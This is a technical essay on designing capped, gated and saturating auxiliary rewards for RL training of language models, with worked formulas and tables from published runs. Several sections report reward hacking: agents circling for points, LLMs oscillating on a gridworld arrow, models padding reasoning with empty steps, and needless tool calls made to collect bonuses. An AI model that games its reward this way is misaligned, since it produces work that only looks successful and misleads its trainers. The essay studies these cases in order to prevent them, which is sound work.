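*GDPO* (2026) introduced a variant of GRPO for training with several rewards. The variant standardises each reward within the group before adding them, so it can distinguish responses that reach the same total in different ways. This also removes the protection that mixed groups offer. In the five-answer example, the gap between the larger and smaller bonus is 1.34 instead of 0.12 before GDPO's final rescaling, and dividing the bonuses by ten does not change it. A designer who uses GDPO has to control the bonus through the weight applied after standardising, because the height of the cap has no effect.

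In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) calculate how large this effect can be. In a group of eight correct answers where one has a lower bonus than the others, that answer scores −2.47 whether the difference is 0.01 or 0.5. In a group with four correct answers, all with the full bonus, and four wrong ones, each wrong answer scores −1.87. A correct answer whose bonus is only 0.01 lower than the rest of its group's can therefore score worse than a wrong answer in another group.

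They then trained three models with GDPO on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. Each task had a gated length reward, which gave full reward up to a reference length and fell to zero at twice that length. Late in training of the 4-billion-parameter model, 16% of the mathematics groups contained only correct answers, so length alone ranked those answers. Removing the auxiliary rewards raised this model's mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered its writing score by 5.3. Halving their weight raised the mathematics score far less. Leng and colleagues point out that length alone still ranks the answers in an all-correct group at any positive weight.

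The proposed remedy, CONCUR, gives the same auxiliary score to all responses that already have the full main reward. For other responses, it stops the auxiliary reward from reversing the main reward's ranking. Mathematics scores were at least 6.3 points higher than with GDPO on all three models. However, training no longer favours the shorter of two correct mathematics answers, even though the designer may have added the length reward for that purpose.

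### Making the size of the cap count again

A simpler remedy is to set a minimum value for the divisor. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes an experimental run with a minimum of 0.05. In the four-answer example, this would reduce the advantages from ±1 to ±0.45, and dividing the bonuses by ten would reduce them further, to ±0.045. The developers changed other settings in the same run, so its results do not show how much the minimum contributed.

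Dr. GRPO goes further and skips the division, only subtracting the group's mean (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026), so the four advantages would be ±0.0225. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that skipping the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and clean. Skipping the division may not be enough for a bonus, however. When Leng and colleagues removed it from GRPO, the mathematics score was still more than six points below that of the run without auxiliary rewards. Small updates in one direction can probably still add up over hundreds of steps if nothing opposes them.

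Many recipes also discard groups whose scores are all equal, and the effect depends on which score the filter uses. If it uses only correctness, it removes all-correct groups, so the bonus is never the only source of reward differences within a group. If it uses total reward, it keeps all-correct groups whenever their bonuses differ.

### When every response gets the same amount

The push disappears once every response in a group receives the same bonus. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove this for an auxiliary term that settles at a constant C. The total reward is then r + C, where r is the main reward. Adding C raises the group's mean by C and leaves its standard deviation unchanged, so

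A = ((r + C) − (mean(r) + C)) / std(r) = (r − mean(r)) / std(r)

which is the advantage without the term. They state the result for a term that depends on the training step and eventually stops changing. The algebra needs less than that. The amount can differ between prompts and between steps, as long as all responses in a group receive it.

The bonus saturates when all four correct answers have made at least 30 tool calls. Each then earns 0.09, and the bonus contributes nothing to the update, however large the cap. If the bonus is gated and the group also contains wrong answers, only the correct ones receive it. Even so, the scores take only two values, 0.99 and 0, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as 0.9 and 0. *Predictable GRPO* lists the loss of differences within groups as a way for training to fail, but for a capped bonus it is the intended end state.

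The proposition also covers scheduled decay if the weight reaches zero, since every response then receives C = 0. Until then, the schedule may weaken the bonus's effect much less than it appears to. One example is the citation bonus that starts at 0.05 per citation and halves every 1,000 steps. If the citation counts within a group have a standard deviation of 2, Gwak and Ritter's formula implies that the advantages in an all-correct group fall to half their size only when the standard deviation of the bonuses has shrunk to ε. This takes about 16,600 steps with ε = 10⁻⁶ and about 10,000 with ε = 10⁻⁴. In groups with both correct and incorrect responses, the bonus's effect fades roughly on schedule. A designer who wants the effect to end should set the weight to exactly zero at some point.

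Under group normalisation, when every answer in a group is correct and only some earn a bonus, shrinking the bonus does not weaken the incentive to earn it unless the bonus reaches zero. Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write proofs with a textbook it could search. A correct proof earned 1 and a wrong one −1. A correct proof with at least one successful tool call also earned a bonus, which fell from 1 to 0.25 over 50 training steps. In a group of eight with four wrong proofs, two correct ones with tool calls and two correct ones without, this schedule cuts the advantage gap between correct proofs with and without tool calls from 0.77 to 0.23. If all eight are correct and half used the tool, the gap stays at 2.

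### Weighting a reward by the room it has left

A designer can instead tie the weight to how close a reward is to its ceiling. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, propose a method called SA-MRPO that does this at every update. It measures the saturation s of each reward as the batch average's position between the reward's minimum (0) and maximum (1). It standardises each reward within its group, as GDPO does, and multiplies the result by

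w·(1 − s)^γ

where w is the designer's weight and γ sets the strength of the discount. At s = 0.9, the weight falls to 0.1w with γ = 1 and to 0.01w with γ = 2. With γ = 0, the method is the same as GDPO. Because the discount comes after the division within the group, that division cannot cancel it. A final rescaling over the whole batch affects all rewards alike, so only their relative saturation matters. If the bonus and the main reward are both at 0.9, their balance does not change.

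The discount can change whether training encourages or discourages a response. Suppose the bonus is at s = 0.9, correctness is at s = 0.5 and their weights are equal. A response scores 1.5 standard deviations above its group's mean on the bonus and 1 below it on correctness. With γ = 0, its combined advantage before the final rescaling is +0.5, so training makes it more likely. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the advantage changes sign at γ = ln(1.5)/ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.25. With γ = 1 it is −0.35, so training makes the response less likely.

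In their most informative experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with rewards for correctness and length. The length reward stayed at its maximum up to 1,024 tokens and fell to zero at 2,048. Each row for a trained model averages three runs.

| Setting | Correctness reward | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.327 | 0.419 |
| GDPO (γ = 0) | 0.448 | 0.997 |
| γ = 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.986 |
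| γ = 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.966 |
| γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 |
| γ = 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 |

With a higher γ, the model earned less length reward but gave more correct answers. On four outside benchmarks, the GDPO model averaged 42.6% accuracy, below the untrained model's 47.8%, and its responses averaged 487 tokens. The length reward was no higher at 487 tokens than at 1,000, so the responses seem to have drifted past a threshold, probably because of the few that were still too long. With γ = 0.75, accuracy was 49.9% and responses averaged 856 tokens, still far fewer than the untrained model's 2,212. SAW, a rival method that weights rewards by how much they vary, reached 47.4% at the same length. Plain GRPO reached only 33.2%, but its reward also included a format term and a KL term, so the comparison is not fair.

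The gains were smaller and less consistent elsewhere. In three further mathematics set-ups, with one training run each, SA-MRPO beat GDPO in 12 of 15 benchmark comparisons, but more of its responses exceeded the 4,000-token budget in 10 of them. The share over budget was never more than 1.7%. In programming, where the second reward was for code that runs without errors, SA-MRPO passed more tests on three of four benchmarks. On Codeforces, for example, the pass rate rose from 10.6% to 12.9%, but the share of programs with errors also rose, from 8.6% to 9.0%. On the fourth benchmark, TACO, both measures got worse.

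The method also depends on a sensible ceiling. If good responses rarely reach it, s stays low and the term keeps most of its weight, even when little real improvement remains. Errors in the reward can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues set the length reward to zero for a random 30% of responses, which makes length look less saturated than it is. Correctness fell by 2.1 points with γ = 0.75 and by 5.9 with GDPO, so the discount still did better than fixed weights in these single runs.

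### What happens after the bonus is gone

Once a bonus has faded to zero, or every response has reached the cap, the bonus neither reinforces nor discourages the behaviour. Whether the behaviour lasts then depends on the main reward, any penalty on the behaviour and the KL penalty. The main reward can act only on differences between responses in the same group. If all eight responses have ten citations, training can't favour a shorter list, even if shorter lists would score better.

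The main reward can suppress a behaviour quite strongly. Kong and colleagues' model called the textbook tool in 36.9% of its attempts before training. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy from 51.5% to 74.9% and cut tool use to 6.7%. With the fading bonus, tool use rose to 79.9% and accuracy to 77.0%. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that use tools on images. Under ordinary training, tool use fell towards zero while accuracy improved. A bonus quickly increased tool use, but raising it to 100% improved accuracy only marginally.

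These runs show the pressure a behaviour would face without a bonus, but not what happens when a designer removes one. That pressure may also change during training. Kong and colleagues' untrained model scored 51.5% with the textbook and 55.7% without it, so rewarding correctness alone would have discouraged using the textbook. After training with the bonus and a second signal that penalised wasteful calls, the model scored 79.5% with the textbook and 71.7% without it. By then, rewarding correctness alone would probably have sustained some use of the textbook.

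*R1-Searcher* (2025) applies this idea in two training stages. In the first, the model earns 0.5 for searching at least once and nothing for a correct answer. The second drops the search reward and rewards correct answers, so searching raises the reward only when it helps the model answer correctly. A bonus's effect also depends on the model's earlier habits. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used a cropping tool. The bonus clearly changed how Qwen2.5-VL used the tool, but had much less effect on Qwen3-VL, which could already use it.

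Padding differs from a useful tool. If extra citations never affect whether the answer counts as correct, the main reward doesn't discourage them, and removing the bonus would probably leave most of them in place. To reduce the number, a designer would need to penalise citations or keep a KL penalty against the original model. A citation penalty would work only if some sampled answers still had fewer citations than others.

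## Deciding what the cap applies to

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggested capping as one of ten possible remedies for reward hacking. They proposed it for exploits that rarely work but yield very large rewards, such as those that use a bug in the program that computes the reward. An exploit that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and yields a million points adds 100 points to the average reward. With a cap of 10 points per attempt, it adds 0.001.

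"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warns that capping does not stop an exploit that earns an ordinary reward. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes and earn exactly what it would earn in a spotless office, so any cap that lowers the reward for closing its eyes also lowers the reward for cleaning.

They also warned that a designer may need to cap the total reward rather than the reward at each time step. With a cap of 1 per step, an agent can still collect 1,000 in an episode of 1,000 steps. If finishing the task earns 10, an agent that finds a way to earn 1 per step exceeds that after ten steps. Lowering the cap to 0.01 per step reduces the maximum to 10, but a longer episode would raise it again, whereas a cap on the total limits the reward at any episode length.

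### A boat that goes in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats but score points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to hit them repeatedly. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the course, the agent scored 20% more than human players on average.

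No single hit earned an unusual amount, so a cap on each hit would have changed nothing. A cap on the score for the whole episode, set at the best score a finishing boat can reach, would have helped a little by making circling worth the same as racing instead of more.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a miniature version. The track is a ring of eight cells, four of which have arrows pointing clockwise. Entering an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow earns 3, and every step subtracts 1. A score hidden from the agent counts clockwise steps minus anticlockwise ones. A clockwise lap takes eight steps and enters four arrow cells, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4, or 0.5 per step. An agent can also step onto one arrow and back off repeatedly. That earns 3 − 2 = 1 every two steps, which is also 0.5 per step, but the hidden score stays at about zero.

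Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the game into text and trained four Qwen2.5 models on it with GRPO, with 50 steps per episode. Before training, the models averaged between −24 and −36 on the observed reward. All of them learned to step back and forth on a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward levelled off at about +22, while the hidden reward ended near 0, against a maximum of about +50. (The 14-billion-parameter run stopped before it had fully converged.)

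The episode length explains this plateau. Fifty steps at 0.5 each come to 25, so models scoring +22 were cheating almost as efficiently as the game allows. With 100 steps, the same behaviour could earn up to 50. The flat curve looks the same as that of a model that has mastered the race.

A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the game. It averaged 48.42 on the hidden reward and 24.07 on the observed one, which is almost the same observed reward as the cheating models got. Perfect laps and perfect cheating earn the same observed reward at every step (+2, −1, +2, −1 and so on), so no cap, threshold or decay that depends only on those rewards can favour the laps over the cheating.

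Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration, because the models settled on the exploit before they had sampled a full lap. That is probably part of the cause, but sampling laps would not have taught the models to prefer them, because the rewards were equal. With equal rewards, the outcome depends on what a model tends to do at the start and what it happens to try. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), ten small PPO agents trained on the same rewards all learned to circle the track.

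### Rewarding progress rather than steps

To separate the laps from the exploit, the designer has to change what earns the reward. DeepMind (2020) uses the CoastRunners boat to illustrate the standard condition that extra rewards along the way must be potential-based, or they can change which policy is best. A potential-based reward is the change in some measure of progress, so going back loses whatever going forward earned. In the gridworld, the designer could subtract 3 for backing off an arrow. Stepping back and forth would then lose 2 every two steps, while a lap would still earn 4.

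Like the bonuses in Metoyer's grid world, these rewards have a built-in limit on their total, provided the measure of progress has a maximum.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to mathematics. They rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for correct answers and added scores from a second model that rated each reasoning step. No step could score more than 1, but the number of steps was unlimited. The model learned to add short, empty steps, some just a word or an emoji. One response collected 146.42 in total, while a correct answer was worth 5. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after the first pass through the training data. A model trained on correctness alone reached 30.6%.

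They tried two remedies. The first, Clip, replaces each step's score r with

min(r − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. A good step earns 0 and a poor one loses something, so extra steps can never raise the total. The second, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for correctness. If the steps before the last one score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, they earn 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. These add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, and filler added later cannot change that.

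Accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. Bounding the sum therefore removed the damage, but the step scores improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over rewarding correctness alone. Two better-known remedies, a fixed penalty per step and dividing the reward by length, did worse in a test on artificial solutions. Both could still give repetition a higher reward than the correct solution.

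Anything that counts steps depends on what counts as a step, which the model may be able to influence. *ExpRL* (2026) split responses into steps at the headings the model wrote. After training with step rewards and a length-clipping penalty, many responses had only one heading or none. A related model trained without length clipping kept a much wider range of heading counts. A designer who caps the reward per step should use a unit the model cannot redefine, such as a completed tool call.

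### Capping the error in each response

The designer must also choose which part of the score to cap. Kwa and colleagues supply the most useful theory here. They write the proxy reward as

U = V + X

where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error. If the designer does not value a bonus for its own sake, the bonus is part of X.

The results depend on how common extreme values are under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, policies can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

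Their construction raises the probability of responses scoring above a large threshold t to c/t, leaving everything else in proportion. Those responses each score at least t, so they contribute at least c to the average. The table shows the results for c = 10 and two reference distributions, a heavy-tailed one where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t² and a light-tailed one where it is e^(−t).

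| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy-tailed reward, the policy can get the same gain in average reward with ever less KL divergence by making the exploit rarer and more extreme. Nearly all its responses stay the same, so if utility is light-tailed, average utility stays at the reference policy's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They add that such policies are only one kind of high-scoring policy and that training may not find them.

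The earlier result that true quality can rise without limit under a KL penalty requires the error to be both light-tailed and independent of utility.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how extreme scores affect a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The researchers raised a small reward model's scores to powers as high as 10, keeping the sign, which preserved the ranking of responses but stretched the extremes. Under a KL penalty, the stretched training reward generally kept rising as the model drifted, while the rating from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties, which penalize large increases in a response's probability more heavily, the stronger model's rating usually rose and levelled off. The researchers did not test a cap, which compresses the top scores,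 but their results suggest that the size of those scores matters even when the ranking stays the same.

Capping X for every response makes the error light-tailed. Capping the average over many responses does not work. If 1% of responses score 1,000, they alone bring the average to 10, and a cap of 10 on the average leaves their scores unchanged. Kwa and colleagues show that with a bounded function of the average and a heavy-tailed error, every near-optimal policy has roughly the same utility as the reference policy. Once the average is near its ceiling, a policy can gain only by reducing the KL divergence, and it can reduce it most by relying on rare, extreme exploits.

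### Why a bounded error can still mislead

That the reward's error is independent of true quality is a separate assumption, and a cap does not make it true. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed. Optimising a learned reward model too hard can still lower true quality, and they suspect this happens because error and quality are dependent.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what dependence does when quality and error follow a joint normal distribution, which is light-tailed. Let quality have variance a, the error variance b, and let their covariance be c. Among responses with a proxy reward above some high level m, average quality is then close to

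m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that expected quality grows with the proxy reward m whenever quality varies more than the error. If the error varies more, the sign can flip. With a quality variance of a = 1, an error variance of b = 4 and a covariance of c = −1.5, expected quality is −0.25m, so selecting for a higher proxy reward selects for worse responses. They also construct a heavy-tailed error whose dependence on quality drives quality to its minimum.

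To see how this affects the choice of cap, suppose the reference policy writes three kinds of answer, and each earns a reward equal to its quality plus a citation bonus that has no value of its own.

| Answer | Share under the reference policy | Quality | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Padded | 10% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

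With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy gives these results:

| What the designer caps | Careful | Ordinary | Padded | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.20 |
| The bonus, at 1.0 | 24% | 10% | 66% | 0.43 |
| The bonus, at 0.5 | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.88 |
| The total, at 1.0 | 32% | 35% | 32% | 0.60 |

Capping the bonus at 1.0 bounds the error, but the padded answer still earns 1.2 against the careful answer's 1.1. Average quality falls below the reference policy's 0.60. The padded answer earns more whenever the cap on the bonus is above 0.9. The cap has to be small compared with the differences in quality between answers.

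Capping the total at 1.0 gives careful and padded answers the same reward, so they keep their original one-to-one ratio however weak the KL penalty is. The average capped reward rises from 0.84 to 0.93, while average quality stays at 0.60. No other cap on the total would put the careful answer ahead of the padded one, because a cap can make two totals equal but can't reverse their order.

A cap on the total can also remove differences that the designer cares about. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed and are also the real goal. If the designer compresses those profits into a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss rather than a large one.

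### A procedure for placing the cap

Suppose a search agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.05 for each search and 0.05 for each citation, and can make at most 200 searches per response. A designer could place the caps as follows.

1. **Score a cheat by hand.** Write out the easiest cheat next to an honest response and add up the reward for each, step by step. If the two earn the same amounts, as in the boat race, no cap will separate them, and the designer has to change what the term counts. For instance, it could count only searches whose results the answer uses.

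2. **Work out the largest possible sum.** Here, 200 searches at 0.05 come to 10, ten times the reward for being right, so the search bonus needs a cap over the whole response. A cap per step is worth adding only when a single step can receive an extreme score, for example from a learned judge. A fixed payment of 0.05 does not need one.

3. **Cap the bonus before adding it to the main reward.** With a search bonus S, the reward is c + min(S, C), where c is 1 or 0 for correctness and C is the cap. A correct answer then keeps its full lead of 1 over a wrong answer with the same bonus. The formula min(c + S, C) would shrink or erase that lead for any response that reaches the cap.

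4. **Cap the sum of the bonuses if one response can earn several.** Separate caps can still add up to too much. But a shared cap alone lets the model fill the whole allowance with whichever behaviour is easiest, perhaps 200 searches and no citations. If the designer wants both, each bonus needs its own cap as well.

5. **Cap the total only when the parts are inseparable.** This happens when a learned reward model gives the whole response a single score that mixes quality with error. The cap should then sit above the scores of good honest responses, because training cannot distinguish between responses that have reached it. A right-or-wrong reward already has a maximum of 1 and needs no cap.

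## Setting the size, slope and conditions of a capped bonus

After deciding what to cap, a designer still has to choose three settings. The slope is how much each unit of the behaviour adds to the reward, the size is the most it can add in total, and the gate is the set of other conditions that must hold before it adds anything. Bonuses for tool use are a good example because tool calls are easy to count and several groups have published both their formulas and what went wrong.

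### A search bonus taken apart

*LexiHorizon* trains a 9-billion-parameter model to answer hard questions by searching the web. Its search engine is sensitive to wording, so a query with the wrong alias for a person may find nothing, and the developers wanted the model to keep trying. A judge model grades each answer y as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Before penalties for bad formatting and repetition, the reward is

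R = 0.9y + min(0.005·n, 0.15) × 0.9y

where n is the number of tool calls. The bonus stops growing at 30 calls.

| Tool calls | Correct answer (y = 1) | Half-correct (y = 0.5) | Wrong (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.450 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.945 | 0.473 | 0 |
| 30 | 1.035 | 0.518 | 0 |
| 60 | 1.035 | 0.518 | 0 |

The slope determines how much a call can reduce accuracy and still raise the average reward. On a correct answer, each call up to the thirtieth adds only 0.0045. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and the model is right with probability A. The average reward with n calls is then 0.9A × (1 + 0.005n), and one more call raises it unless that call lowers A by more than about 0.5% of its current value. At 60% accuracy, that is 0.3 percentage points per call. With a steeper slope, each call could reduce accuracy by more and still raise the average reward.

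This subsidy ends at 30 calls, after which another call raises the reward only if it improves the answer. The cap also limits the bonus to 15% of the answer reward, so a policy that makes 30 calls can lose up to 13% of its accuracy (1 − 1/1.15) and still earn at least as much reward as one that makes none.

The gate is the multiplication by 0.9y. A wrong answer earns nothing however long the model searched, and a half-correct answer earns half the bonus. Without the gate, every response with 30 calls would earn the full 0.15, and the model could afford to lose far more accuracy, especially on questions where it has little to begin with:

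| Accuracy with no calls | Break-even accuracy with 30 calls, gated | Break-even accuracy with 30 calls, ungated |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52.2% | 43.3% |
| 20% | 17.4% | 3.3% |

*LexiHorizon* also clips the total reward to a range, which could move the cap, but does not give the range's limits. If the upper limit were 1, the reward for a correct answer would reach it on the 23rd call, while the reward for a half-correct answer would keep rising until the 30th. Anyone copying the formula should check that the limit on total reward does not take effect before the bonus reaches its intended cap.

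### Where the calls settled

*LexiHorizon* plots the number of tool calls rising during training and then levelling off, but gives averages only for the finished models at test time. The main model averaged 54.9 calls per question, nearly twice the number at which the bonus stops growing.

Two other versions trained with the same bonus behaved quite differently. The main model sees only its five most recent search results in full. A version that kept every result in view averaged 29.5 calls. Its responses probably did not cluster at the cap of 30, even though the average was close to it, because one response in twenty made 67 calls or more. In a version with half the context length, many attempts ran out of context before reaching an answer, tool use dropped sharply and reward fell to nearly zero. The gate may have made it harder for this version to recover, since a search that does not lead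 to at least a partly correct answer earns nothing.

With the bonus held fixed, the number of calls depended heavily on what the model could do with the results. None of the runs removes the bonus or changes its slope or cap, so they don't test the cap itself. They also can't show how much the bonus contributed to the gain in accuracy over the untrained model, which was 8.7 percentage points on one benchmark.

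The calls beyond 30 were also harmful. The developers looked at 55 searches in which the system had removed a result containing useful evidence. The model had first noted the evidence in its reasoning in all 23 searches with up to 40 calls, but had failed to do so in 11 of the 32 longer ones.

### What happens without a gate

In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a gated bonus, which is given only when a condition is met. They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge that can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature before picking the better of two long answers. A correct judgement earns 1, plus up to 0.5 more for choosing suitable tools. An incorrect judgement earns no tool bonus. They compared this design with three others.

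| Tool reward | Range of total reward | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Gated, weight 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | Baseline |
| None | 0 to 1 | Little searching, shorter responses, lower accuracy |
| Gated, weight 1 | 0 to 2 | No significant difference from baseline |
| Ungated | −0.5 to 1.5 | Excessive searching in training and evaluation |

Doubling the weight made little difference. The two gated versions averaged 89.60% and 86.90% accuracy over three test sets, and the gap was not significant in a t-test. Removing the gate changed the behaviour, although the term was still bounded.

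The ranges suggest why. Without the gate, the tool term could apparently add or subtract up to 0.5, so a wrong judgement with the best tool score and a right judgement with the worst one both earned 0.5. With the gate, the wrong judgement would earn 0 and the right one at least 1. A bound limits how much the model can gain from a behaviour, but does not make the model do anything useful to earn it.

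Hu and colleagues describe the excessive searching but give no search counts, so its scale is unknown. The ungated version also differs in that it can subtract reward for poor tool choices, and some of the extra searching may have been an attempt to avoid that penalty.

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result. A model whose tool rewards were tied to its answers made few calls, while one rewarded for any tool call made many, often redundant ones. But the gate had a drawback here too, because the model became cautious and explored less. The researchers preferred to train in two stages, first rewarding tool use directly and then rewarding only accuracy. In the second stage, the model still made three to five calls per question, compared with about one for a model trained on accuracy throughout.

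### What a correctness gate lets through

Gating the bonus on correctness does not test whether the tool helped. A model can answer correctly from its input alone, make one pointless call and still receive the bonus.

*Diversity Over Frequency* tested a bonus with this kind of gate and the lowest possible cap. A correct answer earned extra if the model had zoomed in on the image at least once, and further zooms earned nothing more. With the bonus, every response used the tool by the end of training, but accuracy was 59.9%, against 59.2% without it. Partway through training, the model was making roughly three times as many crops per question as the one trained without a bonus, but the crops overlapped just as much, so they mostly covered the same places. Its written reasoning also got shorter. On a separate test of depth perception, accuracy fell from 77.6% before training to 74.5% with the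 bonus and 76.7% without it.

The researchers also tried a bonus proportional to

max(H − u, 0)

for each response that used the tool, where u is the share of attempts at that question that used it and H is a target share. The bonus shrinks as use approaches the target and vanishes once it gets there, so one might expect use to settle near H. It reached nearly 100% within 20 training steps. This bonus stops pushing at the target but never pushes back. Questions still below the target also go on paying, and a habit the model learns on those questions probably carries over to the rest.

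*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* helps explain why so many extra calls improve accuracy so little. Its bonus for correct answers with a crop made Qwen2.5-VL crop more often, both on questions it failed without the tool and on questions it could already answer. Cropping then corrected more wrong answers, but it also made more correct answers wrong. Even when trained without the bonus, the model could answer 63% of the test questions without the tool. A bonus that requires only a correct answer and a crop rewards cropping on any of those questions, even though the tool has nothing to fix.

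The paper suggests rewarding tool calls that correct an answer the model would otherwise get wrong, and penalising calls that spoil one it would get right. This would be a much better condition for the bonus, but it would take more compute, because the designer has to run the model without the tool to find out which questions it already gets right.

### A term that rewarded using no tools

Giving the full bonus for zero tool calls can teach a model not to use the tool. *S1-VL* (2026), a report by the group ScienceOne AI, describes a 32-billion-parameter model that answers scientific questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them, up to eight times per question. The original reward gave 0.5 for a right answer, up to 0.3 for consistency and up to 0.2 for using tools sparingly. The last term gave full marks for zero calls or one, and less for each call after that. The developers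 meant it to discourage needless cropping, but the model stopped using the tool altogether.

This term is the same for zero calls and one, so the rest of the reward determines which the model learns to prefer. The consistency score averages two checks, one on whether the reasoning supports the answer and one on whether the last crop contains the evidence needed. A response with no crop skips the second check. A bad crop could therefore lower the reward by 0.15, half of the consistency reward, and the model could avoid that loss by not cropping. Training would settle at zero calls unless cropping improved accuracy enough to make up for the risk.

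The revised reward splits the 0.2 in two. One half is a flat 0.1 for using the tool at all. The other is worth nothing for zero calls and 0.1 for one, then falls along a cosine curve to nothing at eight. Taking the same curve for both versions, the tool terms contribute:

| Tool calls | Original reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 0.122 | 0.161 |
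| 8 | 0 | 0.100 |

The model now earns the most reward by making one call, unless further calls improve accuracy. The first call adds 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 a bad crop can subtract. A second call lowers the reward by only 0.005, so it is worthwhile if it raises accuracy by about one percentage point. The fifth call has the largest penalty, 0.022, but this is still small next to the reward for a right answer, so the model can make several calls when they help.

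*S1-VL* reports that the revision ended the collapse, citing steadier reward curves. But the new resting point has its own problem, because the revised reward gives 0.2 for one crop whether or not the question calls for it. This works against the developers' effort to teach the model when cropping is unnecessary. They had moved examples where cropping added little into a separate set to be solved by reasoning alone.

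Before training, a designer can catch this kind of error by writing out the reward for zero, one and two uses of the tool. If zero uses earn as much reward as one, any small disadvantage to using the tool will probably push its use to zero.

### Reaching the maximum by brute force

A reward term can also have its maximum in the right place and still let the model reach it in the wrong way. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions by chaining calls to specialised tools. Each question had an average of 3.15 reference calls. One of the rewards was recall, defined as the share of reference calls that the model made with the right arguments. Recall cannot exceed 1, and a model that makes exactly the reference calls scores 1.

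The trained model made an average of 18.33 tool calls per question. About half of them repeated a tool it had already used, and 97% of its attempts ran out of budget before giving an answer. An extra call could raise recall but never lower it, and the reward did not depend on the final answer, so the model had no incentive to stop.

Dariani and colleagues then replaced recall with F1, a score that also falls with each unneeded call. If a response makes all three reference calls and k others, its recall stays at 1, while

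F1 = 6/(6 + k)

which is 0.67 with three extra calls and 0.29 with fifteen. Three variants of this reward brought the average to between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question, and every attempt ended with an answer. Few published tool rewards bring a count so close to the intended level. The price is that someone must know the right calls in advance.

A designer who has reference calls but is less confident that they are the only good route can leave some slack. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) combines a recall reward with a penalty for excess calls that starts only beyond a margin. In its example, a task with four reference calls allows six before any penalty applies. Extra calls within the margin leave the reward unchanged, while calls beyond it lower the reward, which a cap alone does not do.

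### Choosing the settings

Suppose a designer is training a model to answer legal questions from a database, and a judge grades the answers on *LexiHorizon*'s five-point scale. The designer must first decide how many searches a good answer should contain. In a pilot run, the designer can have the untrained model make two, four, six or ten searches and see where the grades stop improving, say at six. Any questions that need no search should have a separate rule. *Synthesize and Reward* gives such tasks a reward of 1 for making no tool calls and 0 for making any.

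The designer then sets the cap at six, because a strong bonus makes the typical number of searches equal to the cap. If extra searches are expensive or crowd out useful material, the designer also needs a small penalty, perhaps starting at the ninth search.

Next comes the size. The whole bonus should be smaller than one step of answer quality, so that no amount of searching can lift an answer above a better one. If the bonus multiplies the answer reward by up to 1 + f, the tightest case is between the top two grades:

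0.75 × (1 + f) < 1

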